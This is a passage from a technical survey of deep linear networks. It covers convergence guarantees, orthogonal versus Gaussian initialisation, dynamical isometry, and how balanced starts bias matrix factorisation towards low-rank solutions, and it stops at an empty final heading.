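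Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with finite steps converges in a number of steps proportional to $N^3\ln(1/\epsilon)$. With three layers and a square target of norm 1, their bound is about 41,000 steps times a logarithm, roughly a hundredth of the bound from the deficiency-margin theorem at $c=0.5$. When they tuned the learning rate for each depth, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt N$ for the target $-I$ and to $N$ for random Gaussian targets. With six layers and the target $-I$, networks that started near the identity spent time escaping a saddle, while those with the asymmetric start never came near one.

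Another approach adds fixed matrices at the input and output. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) proves that, if these matrices are suitably chosen, training that starts with the hidden layers at the identity can reach the global minimum. For one choice, a width equal to the number of inputs plus the number of outputs is enough. Other proofs show fast convergence from random starts when the layers are very wide.

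The broadest guarantees place almost no conditions on the start. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, summarise results showing that, under suitable conditions on the layer sizes, gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost all starts. Later work proved general convergence results for gradient descent under mild limits on the step size, without requiring whitened data. These theorems are compatible with Shamir's because convergence from almost every start can still take exponentially long. They are also compatible with the sign and determinant traps because exactly balanced weights form a set of measure zero.

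Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random subset of the data. Nguegnang and colleagues proved that, with suitably decreasing step sizes, stochastic gradient descent converges with probability 1 to the set of critical points, which can include saddles. Their proof requires an added penalty on large weights, which keeps the weights bounded. Whether the same holds for the ordinary squared loss was still open in October 2026.

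## Orthogonal layers, from observation in 2014 to proof in 2020

The identity matrix is a special case of an orthogonal matrix, and Bartlett and colleagues needed a target with the right symmetry for training to work from an identity start. Random orthogonal layers have no preferred directions. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues found that these layers let very deep linear networks train as quickly as shallow ones, and a proof followed in 2020. Square orthogonal layers of equal scale are also balanced, which leaves open whether orthogonality or balance explains the fast training.

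### Learning time and depth on MNIST

Saxe and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment with three initialisations that do not use the task's solution. In the first, each weight is drawn independently at random with variance $1/h$, where $h$ is the layer's width, so that a layer preserves a vector's length on average. In the second, every layer is a random orthogonal matrix. The third uses greedy pretraining, which trains the layers one at a time to reproduce their input before the whole network learns the task.

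The number of steps grew with depth when training started from independent random weights, but not from the other two starts, whose curves were indistinguishable. Both were also faster than the decoupled start with $u_0=0.001$, because their mode strengths begin near 1. Their advantage over independent weights was modest at around six layers, a typical depth for large applications at the time.

A linear network pretrained to reproduce its input learns the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. This gives a decoupled start for the later task only if the task's input directions are the same as these components. Saxe and colleagues found that this condition approximately holds on MNIST. An orthogonal start requires neither this condition nor extra training.

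### Products of random matrices

To see why the random starts differ, write $A_j=W_N\cdots W_{j+1}$ for the product of the layers after layer $j$, and $B_j=W_{j-1}\cdots W_1$ for the product of the layers before it. In this notation, the general equation for the end-to-end matrix is

$$\dot W=-\sum_{j=1}^N A_jA_j^\top\,\nabla L(W)\,B_j^\top B_j .$$

If every layer is square and orthogonal, then $A_jA_j^\top$ and $B_j^\top B_j$ are identity matrices, and the equation becomes $\dot W=-N\,\nabla L(W)$. At the start, a step of size $\eta/N$ therefore has the same first-order effect on the deep network's function as a step of size $\eta$ has on a single matrix. Depth lowers the best step size without increasing the number of steps.

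Independent Gaussian weights with variance $1/h$ give the same result on average, but not in each direction. A single wide Gaussian layer stretches some directions by a factor of up to 2 and almost erases others. The next layer does the same to its own set of directions, and the differences accumulate. Saxe and colleagues computed the resulting singular values numerically for matrices of size 1,000 by 1,000. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, gave the exact distribution for very wide layers. The largest squared singular value of the product is

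$$s_{\max}^2=\frac{(N+1)^{N+1}}{N^N}\approx eN ,$$

so $s_{\max}$ itself grows like $\sqrt N$. The squared singular values have mean 1 at every depth, while their variance is $N$.

Most singular values shrink much faster than the largest one grows. In a deep product, the $i$-th largest is roughly $(1-i/h)^{N/2}$, because a random layer can stretch the $i$-th direction only within the $h-i+1$ dimensions that the earlier directions leave free. The median therefore falls roughly like $2^{-N/2}$.

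| Gaussian layers | Root mean square | Largest singular value | Median singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | about 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 16.5 | about $10^{-15}$ |

For square orthogonal layers, every entry in the last three columns would be 1.

Layers of finite width have a second problem. Each Gaussian layer of width $h$ multiplies the squared length of a fixed vector by a random factor with mean 1, whose logarithm has mean about $-1/h$ and variance about $2/h$. After $N$ layers, the typical squared length has been multiplied by about $e^{-N/h}$, while rare, very large values keep the average factor at 1. The typical factor is 0.90 for 100 layers of width 1,000, but about 0.00005 for 1,000 layers of width 100, where almost every signal vanishes before the output. The ratio of depth to width reappears in the theorems below.

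Saxe and colleagues introduced the term dynamical isometry for the property that Gaussian products lack. A network's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and for a linear network it is $W$. A network has dynamical isometry if as many singular values of the Jacobian as possible lie in a small range around a constant. Errors then travel back through the layers with little distortion. Preserving the average length is necessary for this at large depth, but not sufficient.

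### Which nonlinear networks can have it

A nonlinear layer multiplies its signal by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function to each unit. Saxe and colleagues studied layers with orthogonal weight matrices scaled by a gain $g$. Their activation function was tanh, which is close to the identity for small inputs and levels off at $-1$ and $1$ for large ones. Each layer therefore multiplies a small signal by about $g$. The signal shrinks towards zero if $g<1$ and grows until tanh levels off if $g>1$, so the critical gain is 1.

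Saxe et al. computed Jacobians for tanh networks with 99 weight matrices and 1,000 units per layer. At $g=0.9$, no singular value can exceed $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003. At $g=1$, a substantial fraction of the singular values stayed within a limited range, even when large inputs pushed the first layers far into the nonlinear part of tanh. At $g=1.1$, the singular values were much less spread out than in a Gaussian linear network of the same depth.

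Pennington and colleagues replaced these simulations with a calculation that applies to many activation functions. The Jacobian is now

$$J=D_NW_N\cdots D_1W_1 ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_j$ contains the slope of the activation function at each unit of layer $j$. They first choose the scale of the weights so that the squared singular values of $J$ have mean 1. Otherwise the mean grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. The remaining question is how widely the values spread around this mean.

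For very wide layers, the answer reduces to addition. When one multiplies large independent random matrices whose squared singular values have mean 1, the variances of those squared values add up. A Gaussian weight matrix contributes 1 and an orthogonal one contributes 0. Suppose the activation function has slope 1 at a fraction $p$ of the units and slope 0 at the rest. After rescaling, its squared slopes are $1/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it contributes $(1-p)/p$. The total variance is therefore

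$$\frac Np\ \text{ for Gaussian weights},\qquad \frac{1-p}{p}\,N\ \text{ for orthogonal weights}.$$

ReLU passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its $p$ is $\frac12$ however small the signals are, so an orthogonal ReLU network has a variance of $N$, the same as a Gaussian network with no activation function. Hard tanh passes values between $-1$ and $1$ and clips the rest, so smaller signals bring $p$ closer to 1. To keep the variance near 1 at depth 200, only about one unit in 200 can be clipped. This requires signals with a standard deviation of about 0.36, which makes the network almost linear when training starts.

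To test whether the spread of singular values affects training, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Every network had a mean squared singular value of 1, so only the spread differed. They compared tanh with small weights, tanh with larger weights, and ReLU, each with Gaussian and orthogonal layers, under four optimisers with tuned learning rates. Orthogonal layers clearly beat Gaussian ones only for tanh with small weights, the one case where the theory predicts a large difference. That network also learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, and its speed depended more on the initialisation than on the optimiser.

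The linear theory does not account for two further results. The time that orthogonal tanh networks took to reach about 25% accuracy grew with depth $N$ like $\sqrt N$, whereas in linear networks it would not depend on depth. Learning was fastest from an initialisation with small but noticeable nonlinearity, which kept the singular values closer together later in training than a perfectly isometric initialisation did.

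Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the method to convolutional networks in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018). These networks process images by applying the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position. Their most successful initialisation places a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of each kernel and zeros everywhere else. At the start of training, each layer therefore acts on each image position separately and preserves lengths exactly.

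With this initialisation they trained tanh networks of 10,000 layers, without residual connections or normalisation layers, to 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth. At 4,000 layers on MNIST, a network with orthogonal kernels reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps, while one with Gaussian kernels of the same variance was still below 60% after 90,000.

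Xiao and colleagues found that, despite fast training, test accuracy stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Isometry also did not guarantee good generalisation. When they spread the orthogonal kernels over all positions instead of only the centre, a network of about 2,000 layers still fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to about 70%. They attributed the drop to averaging across neighbouring positions, which gradually removes spatial detail from the signals.

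### Two theorems about width

All this theory describes the network before training, and the weights could lose their good properties after a few steps. This does not happen in linear networks if the layers are wide enough, as Du and Hu (2019) proved in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, and then Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*.

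Both papers give all hidden layers the same width $h$ and use the loss

$$\tfrac12\|\alpha W_N\cdots W_1X-Y\|_F^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac1{\sqrt{h^{N-1}d_N}} .$$

The factor $\alpha$ keeps the expected size of the output equal to that of the input. The data need not be whitened. Let $r$ be the rank of $X$ and $\kappa$ the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. Let $\Phi$ be the best linear map, let $\|\cdot\|$ without a subscript be the largest singular value of a matrix, and let $\zeta$ be the acceptable probability of failure.

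Du and Hu draw every weight from a Gaussian with variance 1. Their theorem requires

$$h\ge C\,N\max\Big\{r\kappa^3d_N(1+\|\Phi\|^2),\ r\kappa^3\ln\tfrac r\zeta,\ \ln N\Big\}$$

for some large constant $C$. Hu and colleagues start each layer as $\sqrt h$ times a random matrix with orthonormal rows or columns. They require at least as many hidden units as inputs, and

$$h\ge C\,\tilde r\kappa^2\Big(d_N(1+\|\Phi\|^2)+\ln\tfrac r\zeta\Big),\qquad \tilde r=\frac{\|X\|_F^2}{\|X\|^2}\le r .$$

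The first condition grows linearly with the depth $N$, and the second does not contain $N$ at all.

Under either condition, gradient descent converges in a number of steps proportional to $\kappa\ln(1/\epsilon)$, the same rate as for a single matrix. With the largest step size that the orthogonal theorem allows, the loss above its minimum falls by at least a fraction $1/(4\kappa)$ per step. If $\kappa=1$, 40 steps reduce it by a factor of 100,000. The deficiency-margin theorem guaranteed a similar reduction only after tens of millions of steps. Both conditions require a wide network, but neither theorem gives a value for $C$, so one cannot calculate how wide a particular network has to be.

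### How the proofs work

Both proofs follow the network's predictions $U=\alpha WX$ instead of its weights. To first order, one step of gradient descent changes them by

$$-\eta\,\alpha^2\sum_{j=1}^N A_jA_j^\top\,(U-Y)\,(B_jX)^\top(B_jX) .$$

For an orthogonal start, $A_jA_j^\top=h^{N-j}I$ and $B_j^\top B_j=h^{j-1}I$, so every term in the sum is equal and the change is exactly

$$-\frac{\eta N}{d_N}\,(U-Y)\,X^\top X .$$

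This is ordinary linear regression with a step size multiplied by $N/d_N$.

The rest of the proof shows that the formula stays approximately true. Suppose the loss has fallen geometrically so far. The gradients have then shrunk geometrically too, and their sum limits how far each layer can have moved. Hu and colleagues obtain the bound

$$\|W_j(t)-W_j(0)\|_F\le R=\frac{8\sqrt{B\,d_N}\,\|X\|}{N\,\sigma_{\min}^2(X)} ,$$

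where $B$ bounds the initial loss and $\sigma_{\min}(X)$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of $X$. Relative to its initial size, a product of up to $N$ layers has then changed by at most

$$\Big(1+\frac R{\sqrt h}\Big)^N-1 .$$

If this is below 0.1, all the partial products remain nearly isometric, so the loss keeps falling geometrically and the argument can continue to the next step.

This bound requires $h$ to exceed a constant times $(NR)^2$. A deeper network has more layers whose changes accumulate, but each layer needs to move only $1/N$ as far, so $NR$ does not depend on $N$. Inserting the bound on the initial loss gives the theorem's width condition.

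Depth enters the argument for Gaussian weights in two places. Du and Hu show that a product of Gaussian layers preserves the length of a given vector to within 10%, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in $h/N$. They need this for all vectors in the span of the data and in the output space, so $h/N$ must be large compared with the dimensions of those spaces. Products of hidden layers can also magnify a change by a factor of order $\sqrt N$, which agrees with the formula for $s_{\max}$. This raises the requirement from $(NR)^2$ to $N(NR)^2$.

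The Gaussian theorem requires a weaker condition than dynamical isometry. A product of wide Gaussian layers distorts most directions badly, but if the data and the output occupy only a few dimensions, training never uses most of those directions. Gaussian initialisation may have done poorly on MNIST because the hidden layers, with 1,000 units, were not much wider than the 784-dimensional input. Neither theorem covers that experiment, because some directions in the raw images have very little variance, which makes $\kappa$ very large.

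### Gaussian networks that are too narrow

Hu and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that Gaussian networks need width that grows with depth to train efficiently. Suppose no layer, input and output included, is wider than a constant times $N^{1-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 0.9, the loss stays between $0.4\|Y\|_F^2$ and $0.6\|Y\|_F^2$ for a number of steps exponential in $N^\gamma$. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of $0.5\|Y\|_F^2$, so the network learns almost nothing during those steps. The result extends Shamir's bound for width one and holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with $N^\gamma$.

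The proof shows that a Gaussian layer of width $h$ multiplies the length of a vector by at most $1-0.1/h$ on average. Over a tenth of the layers, the product of these factors is exponentially small, so typical signals decay to almost nothing. As in Shamir's proof, the gradients are then tiny throughout a region that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave.

The theorem assumes that the expected size of the initial output grows at most polynomially with depth, which is true of standard initialisations. Making all the weights slightly larger to offset the decay would violate this assumption, because in such narrow networks the rare large products would make the expected output size grow exponentially.

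Hu and colleagues compared the theorems with experiments on synthetic data with 16 examples, 1,024 inputs and 10 outputs. They trained networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700, and recorded the loss after 1,258 and 10,000 steps. The width needed for training grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian initialisation, but stayed roughly constant with orthogonal initialisation. The hidden layers were all narrower than the input, which the orthogonal theorem does not allow, so its prediction held somewhat beyond its assumptions.

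### Is this an effect of balance?

The orthogonal start in the theorem is not balanced. With three or more layers, the first matrix has $d_0$ orthonormal columns in a space of $h$ dimensions, and the second is square. Up to the factor $h$, $W_1W_1^\top$ is therefore the projection $\Pi$ onto a $d_0$-dimensional subspace, while $W_2^\top W_2$ is the whole identity. The imbalance is

$$D_1=h\,(I-\Pi) ,$$

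which is zero only if $h=d_0$. Its non-zero eigenvalues are as large as the squared singular values of the layers themselves. The last two layers have a similar imbalance with the opposite sign, and only the square layers in between are balanced with each other. Since the theorem requires $h$ to be a large multiple of $d_N$, the last pair is unbalanced in every network it covers. Gradient flow conserves these imbalances, so training does not remove them.

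When a network has fewer outputs than inputs, balance prevents the equal learning speeds that make orthogonal starts fast. Consider a balanced network with one output whose end-to-end matrix $w$ has length 1. Balance forces every layer to have rank 1, so the hidden layers transmit only one input direction. By the end-to-end equation, the network multiplies the gradient by $N$ along $w$ and by 1 in all other directions. With 100 layers, a step size small enough for the direction of $w$ is initially 100 times too small for the others. The unbalanced orthogonal start transmits all input directions through the hidden layers and multiplies the gradient by $N$ in all of them.

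Balance does not guarantee a good spectrum in square networks either. For example, the balanced network with $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ has a very uneven spectrum. The proof relies on the partial products $A_j$ and $B_j$ each having nearly equal singular values. The end-to-end matrix $W$ need not have this property, and with a wide hidden layer it usually does not, because the last layer discards most of the hidden dimensions.

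Training can fail even when the layers are orthogonal and exactly balanced. At width one, an orthogonal matrix is 1 or $-1$. The network has perfect isometry, but the product of its layers starts with the wrong sign with probability one half. When it does, gradient flow converges to the saddle at the origin, as in the balanced two-layer example with target $-1$.

The same trap exists at any width if the input, the output and all hidden layers have equal size. The product of random orthogonal matrices has determinant 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and a balanced network cannot correct the sign if it differs from that of the target's determinant. So for a full-rank target, half of all such starts fail. The theorem of Hu and colleagues still holds, because its width condition excludes networks whose hidden layers are only as wide as the output.

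### Nearly lazy training and what lies beyond it

The proofs guarantee fast training by showing that the weights stay close to where they started. For the partial products to change by less than 10%, $R/\sqrt h$ must be below about $0.1/N$. In a network with 100 layers, each layer can therefore move by at most about 0.1% of its initial largest singular value. This is close to the lazy regime, so the theorems do not describe the step-by-step learning of modes from small weights, where the layers change completely. The theorems also assume orthogonality only in the starting weights, whereas the optimiser Muon orthogonalises every update.

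Their width conditions require $h$ to exceed a large multiple of the rank or effective rank of the data, so they usually fail when the number of examples and the input dimension are comparable to the width. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, analyse this case for randomly initialised deep linear networks whose hidden representations change during training. They let the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, and use dynamical mean field theory, a method from physics that replaces a large system of interacting variables with equations for a few averages over time. The analysis describes the training and test loss curves for random data but does not guarantee convergence. In this limit, the hidden weights behave like spiked random matrices, in which a few strong directions stand out from a random background.

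## Why balanced starts favour low-rank solutions

Most of the convergence theorems above assume that one end-to-end matrix fits the data better than all others. In many problems infinitely many matrices fit perfectly, and the starting weights then help to decide which of them the network learns. The standard example is matrix completion, in which one knows some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. A streaming service, for instance, knows how some users rated some films and wants to predict the missing ratings. Suppose the matrix is

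$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&x\end{pmatrix},$$

with $x$ missing. The loss counts only the three known entries, so every value of $x$ gives a perfect fit.

If a single weight matrix starts at zero, $x$ stays at 0, because the gradient for that entry is always zero. In a deeper network the entries share weights, so fitting the known entries also changes $x$. The matrix has rank 1 when $x=4$, because its second row is then twice the first. Its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, is 5 at $x=4$ and reaches its minimum of 4 at $x=1$. Statisticians often minimise the nuclear norm instead of the rank because the rank is much harder to minimise, and with enough known entries the two criteria typically select the same matrix.

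Implicit regularisation is a preference among perfect fits that comes from the training method rather than from a term in the loss. In the work below, the hidden layers are wide enough to represent a matrix of any rank, so the architecture does not force the rank to be low.

### The nuclear norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues trained symmetric products $X=UU^\top$ with a square matrix $U$. This is a two-layer linear network with $W_2=U$ and $W_1=U^\top$, and it is exactly balanced because $W_2^\top W_2$ and $W_1W_1^\top$ both equal $U^\top U$. In one experiment they reconstructed a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries in a symmetric matrix of that size. With small steps and a start near zero, gradient descent recovered the matrix accurately, and its solutions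 had close to the minimum nuclear norm.

"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectures that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow converges to the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm, provided that it converges to a perfect fit at all. The paper proves this for measurements $\langle A_i,X\rangle$ whose matrices $A_i$ commute with each other.

A diagonal example shows how the proof works. Let $X=\mathrm{diag}(x_1,x_2)$, with the single measurement $2x_1+x_2=2$. Each entry is the square of a weight, so it grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its coefficient in the measurement. If both entries start at $\alpha$, then $x_1/\alpha$ always equals $(x_2/\alpha)^2$, so $x_2=\sqrt{\alpha x_1}$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the solution approaches $(1,0)$, which has the smallest nuclear norm. Training the two entries directly from zero would give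 $(0.8,\,0.4)$.

Gunasekar and colleagues also ran gradient descent on about 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens. With the factorisation, it found a solution with a nuclear norm of 8,876 and a test error of 0.263. The solution with the minimum nuclear norm, 8,391, had a higher test error of 0.288. Without the factorisation, gradient descent gave a nuclear norm of 20,912 and a test error of 1.0. Some of their simulations also ended above the minimum norm. They thought these gaps might come from the finite size of the starting weights or from numerical error, or might mean that the conjecture was too strong.

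### How balance separates the singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, followed the singular values of the end-to-end matrix during training. Let $W$ have singular values $\sigma_r$, output directions $u_r$ and input directions $v_r$. Each direction keeps length 1, so it can only move perpendicular to itself, and therefore

$$\dot\sigma_r=u_r^\top\dot W v_r .$$

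In a balanced network, the preconditioner multiplies the gradient's component along $u_rv_r^\top$ by $N\sigma_r^{2-2/N}$, which gives

$$\dot\sigma_r=-N\,\sigma_r^{2-\frac2N}\;u_r^\top\nabla L(W)\,v_r .$$

With a balanced start, the singular values follow the learning curve that Saxe and colleagues derived, but without needing their assumptions of a decoupled start and squared loss. Large singular values change quickly and small ones slowly, and the difference grows with depth.

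Consider two singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 that receive the same constant gradient. The ratio of their speeds is $10^{2-2/N}$.

| | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratio of speeds | 1 | 10 | 21.5 |
| Smaller value when the larger reaches 1 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.024 |

With one layer, the smaller value almost catches up. With two layers it stays ten times smaller, and with three it falls further behind.

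A balanced network that starts with full rank keeps full rank at every finite time, so its smaller singular values never reach zero during training. Low rank here means a few large singular values and many tiny ones. A common measure of this is the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are normalised to sum to 1. With two singular values, the effective rank is 2 when they are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

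Arora and colleagues tested the effect of depth by completing random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Their networks had two to four layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer and small Gaussian initial weights. When many entries were known, networks of every depth recovered the matrix, and so did minimising the nuclear norm. With few known entries, the three- and four-layer networks were much more accurate than the two-layer one. The solutions from all the networks had a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. Starting from smaller weights improved the two-layer network's results but did not change those of the deeper networks.

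The existing theory did not predict an effect of depth. Arora and colleagues proved that networks of every depth minimise the nuclear norm in the limit when the measurements commute and the layers start at a small multiple of the identity. They suspected that no single norm could describe the general case.

### Low rank at the price of a large norm

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a problem in which a low norm and a low rank conflict completely. The matrix to complete is

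$$\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has determinant $-1$ for every $x$, so its rank is always 2 and its two singular values multiply to 1. Both are 1 when $x=0$. When $x=10$, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is about 1.06. Increasing $|x|$ therefore lowers the effective rank but raises the norm.

If a balanced network starts with a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive during training, as in the failures of convergence described earlier. Near a good fit, the off-diagonal entries multiply to almost 1, so the diagonal entries must multiply to more than that to keep the determinant positive. When the lower diagonal entry has shrunk to 0.01, the upper one, $x$, must be about 100 or more. As the loss goes to zero, $x$ and every norm of the matrix therefore go to infinity, while the effective rank approaches 1. For common random starts, the determinant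 is positive with probability one half, however small the weights are. Razin and Cohen also proved that the loss reaches zero in this problem for two layers whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity.

This argument depends on balance, because an unbalanced network can change the sign of its determinant, after which $x$ no longer has to grow. In Razin and Cohen's experiments, all runs at first followed the same curve, with $x$ rising as the loss fell, and then diverged from it at different points. Balance, greater depth, smaller steps and smaller weights each strengthened the effect, and the change from two layers to three mattered most.

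Strictly speaking, this problem does not refute the nuclear norm conjecture, which applies only when training converges to a finite matrix. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, found a counterexample with a finite limit. They state it as a symmetric 4 by 4 problem, but it is equivalent to training a two-layer network to complete

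$$\begin{pmatrix}1&R\\R&x\end{pmatrix}$$

for any $R>1$, which is the opening example when $R=2$. The nuclear norm is smallest at $x=1$, where it equals $2R$. They proved that as the starting weights shrink to zero, the trained network approaches $x=R^2$, where the rank is 1 and the nuclear norm is $R^2+1$. With $R=100$, that norm is 10,001, compared with a minimum of 200.

The proof also holds when the two layers start unbalanced, provided that their initial weights are scaled towards zero together and have some component in the direction that grows fastest.

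### Learning one rank at a time

The counterexample comes from a more general description of training with very small weights, which Li and colleagues call greedy low-rank learning. While $W$ is tiny, the gradient hardly changes, and the component of $W$ along each of the gradient's singular directions grows exponentially at its own rate. By the time the fastest-growing component is large enough to affect the loss, the others are negligible in comparison, so the network first finds a rank-1 solution. If this solution fits the data, training ends. Otherwise the network is near a saddle, and $W$ begins to grow in the direction where the remaining gradient is strongest until the network settles on a rank-2 solution, and so on.

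In the example with $R=2$, the gradient at the origin has singular values 2.56 and 1.56. If both directions of $W$ start at $\alpha$ in a two-layer network and the gradient stays constant, the weaker one reaches $\alpha^{0.39}$ by the time the stronger one reaches 1. With $\alpha=0.0001$ this is 0.027, far above its starting value. In a balanced three-layer network, the equation for the singular values shows that the weaker direction reaches only 0.0014. Li and colleagues prove that with three or more layers the distance from the rank-1 solution is at most proportional to $\alpha$, under regularity conditions and with all layers starting at a multiple of the identity. Deeper networks therefore do not need such small initial weights to reach a low-rank solution. Adding many more layers beyond three may help little, since the error is already at most proportional to $\alpha$.

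For two layers, their theorem describes the later ranks only if training approaches each saddle from a typical direction, which they did not prove. In experiments on a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, gradient descent passed the same saddles in the same order as the greedy algorithm.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks of any depth with Gaussian initial weights, without assuming balance. They multiplied the weights by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ go to zero. If the gradient at the origin has a unique largest singular value, the path from the origin converges to that of a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to rotations of the hidden layers. They proved that this happens with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers and with probability at least one half for deeper ones. They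 conjecture that training then moves from saddle to saddle, with the rank rising at each one.

A random start is almost never balanced, but the limiting path begins at the origin, where the imbalance is zero, and gradient flow preserves the imbalance. Jacot and colleagues point out that if their conjecture is correct, all the limiting paths and saddles are exactly balanced.

The early dominance of one mode can temporarily reduce a classifier's accuracy. In a wide two-layer network with tiny Gaussian weights, a mode of strength $s$ initially grows in proportion to $\sinh(2st)$. For strengths 3 and 1, the ratio of the learned strengths starts near 3, as in the target, but is about 56 after one unit of time. The network can thus rank the classes correctly while its outputs are still tiny, then stop doing so once the strongest mode dominates. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky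 (2026) observed accuracy rise, fall and recover in linear networks with two and three layers trained on MNIST, but not in a single-layer model. For one synthetic task, they proved that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to 0, then returns to 100% and stays there.

In classification, layers can also align after a start that is neither small nor balanced. Once the network classifies every example correctly, larger outputs keep lowering losses such as cross-entropy, so the weights may grow without limit. The imbalance stays constant and becomes negligible relative to the weights, which, in a network with one output, drives every layer towards rank 1. Ji and Telgarsky studied this in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018). Jacot and colleagues cite it among works showing that the direction of the learned map approaches a maximum-margin classifier, which separates the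 classes by the widest possible gap. Arora and colleagues note that, with one output, this direction does not depend on depth. The end-to-end map has rank 1 anyway, so the low rank of the layers does not restrict which classifier the network learns.

### Balanced starts that are not small

Small weights and balance often occur together, but they have different effects. The diagonal example with the measurement $2x_1+x_2=2$ is exactly balanced for every starting value $\alpha$. Training from $\alpha=0.0001$ ends near $(0.995,\,0.010)$, which is almost rank 1. Training from $\alpha=1$ ends near $(0.61,\,0.78)$, where the two singular values are similar in size and the nuclear norm is higher than that of the direct solution $(0.8,\,0.4)$. Balance makes large singular values move faster than small ones, but this has little effect if they start equal and move only a short distance.

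Gunasekar and colleagues found the same effect in symmetric 3 by 3 completion problems. They tried 15 patterns of known entries and 10,000 combinations of values for each, leaving out those with no valid solution. When $U$ started with norm 0.00001 or 0.001, most solutions had close to the minimum nuclear norm. This tendency was weaker when $U$ started with norm 1, even though every start was exactly balanced.

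Jacot and colleagues varied the size of independent Gaussian initial weights, so the absolute imbalance changed too. They completed a 30 by 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. Large weights led to solutions of almost full rank, which predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for each. Small weights brought the test error close to zero.

### Networks that are partly lazy and partly balanced

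Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, connected these cases with one formula for two-layer networks. Let the hidden layer have $h$ units, many more than the input or output, and let the weights be independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$. With $\theta=\sigma^2h$, the end-to-end matrix approximately follows

$$\dot W=-\sqrt{WW^\top+\theta^2I}\;\nabla L(W)-\nabla L(W)\,\sqrt{W^\top W+\theta^2I}.$$

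The proof uses the conserved imbalance, which in a wide Gaussian network is approximately $\theta$ times the difference of two orthogonal projections, one for each layer. Its square therefore has a simple form, which, together with the conservation law, determines $W_2W_2^\top$ and $W_1^\top W_1$ from $W$ alone.

The multiplier for a singular value $\sigma_r$ is then $2\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\theta^2}$. This is close to the balanced value $2\sigma_r$ when $\sigma_r$ is far above the threshold $\theta$, and almost constant at $2\theta$, as in the lazy regime, when $\sigma_r$ is far below it.

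| Singular value | Exactly balanced | $\theta=0.1$ | $\theta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.01 | 20.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 20.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 20.0 |

With $\theta=0.1$, the network still favours the largest singular value over the smallest, but by a factor of 10 instead of 100. With $\theta=10$, it no longer favours either.

The imbalance also prevents modes that start with the wrong sign from getting stuck at zero, as they do in an exactly balanced network, because the multiplier in the mixed formula never falls below $2\theta$. A short lazy phase first aligns the network with the target, and then the modes that cross the threshold speed up.

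Tu and colleagues applied this to recovering a low-rank $d$ by $d$ matrix from noisy observations of every entry. With large $d$ and suitable scaling of the other quantities, training can recover the matrix if $\theta$ grows more slowly than $d$. The strong modes then cross the threshold and fit the true matrix before the rest fit the noise. If $\theta$ grows faster than $d$, the network learns signal and noise at the same rate, so no stopping time gives a good estimate.

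Even in the favourable case, the low rank is temporary, because the only perfect fit is the noisy matrix, which has full rank. In a simulation with a true rank of 5, the test error was lowest in a short period after five singular values had converged and before the others grew. In matrix completion, by contrast, the low-rank solution can be the final one.

### Guarantees with and without a balancing penalty

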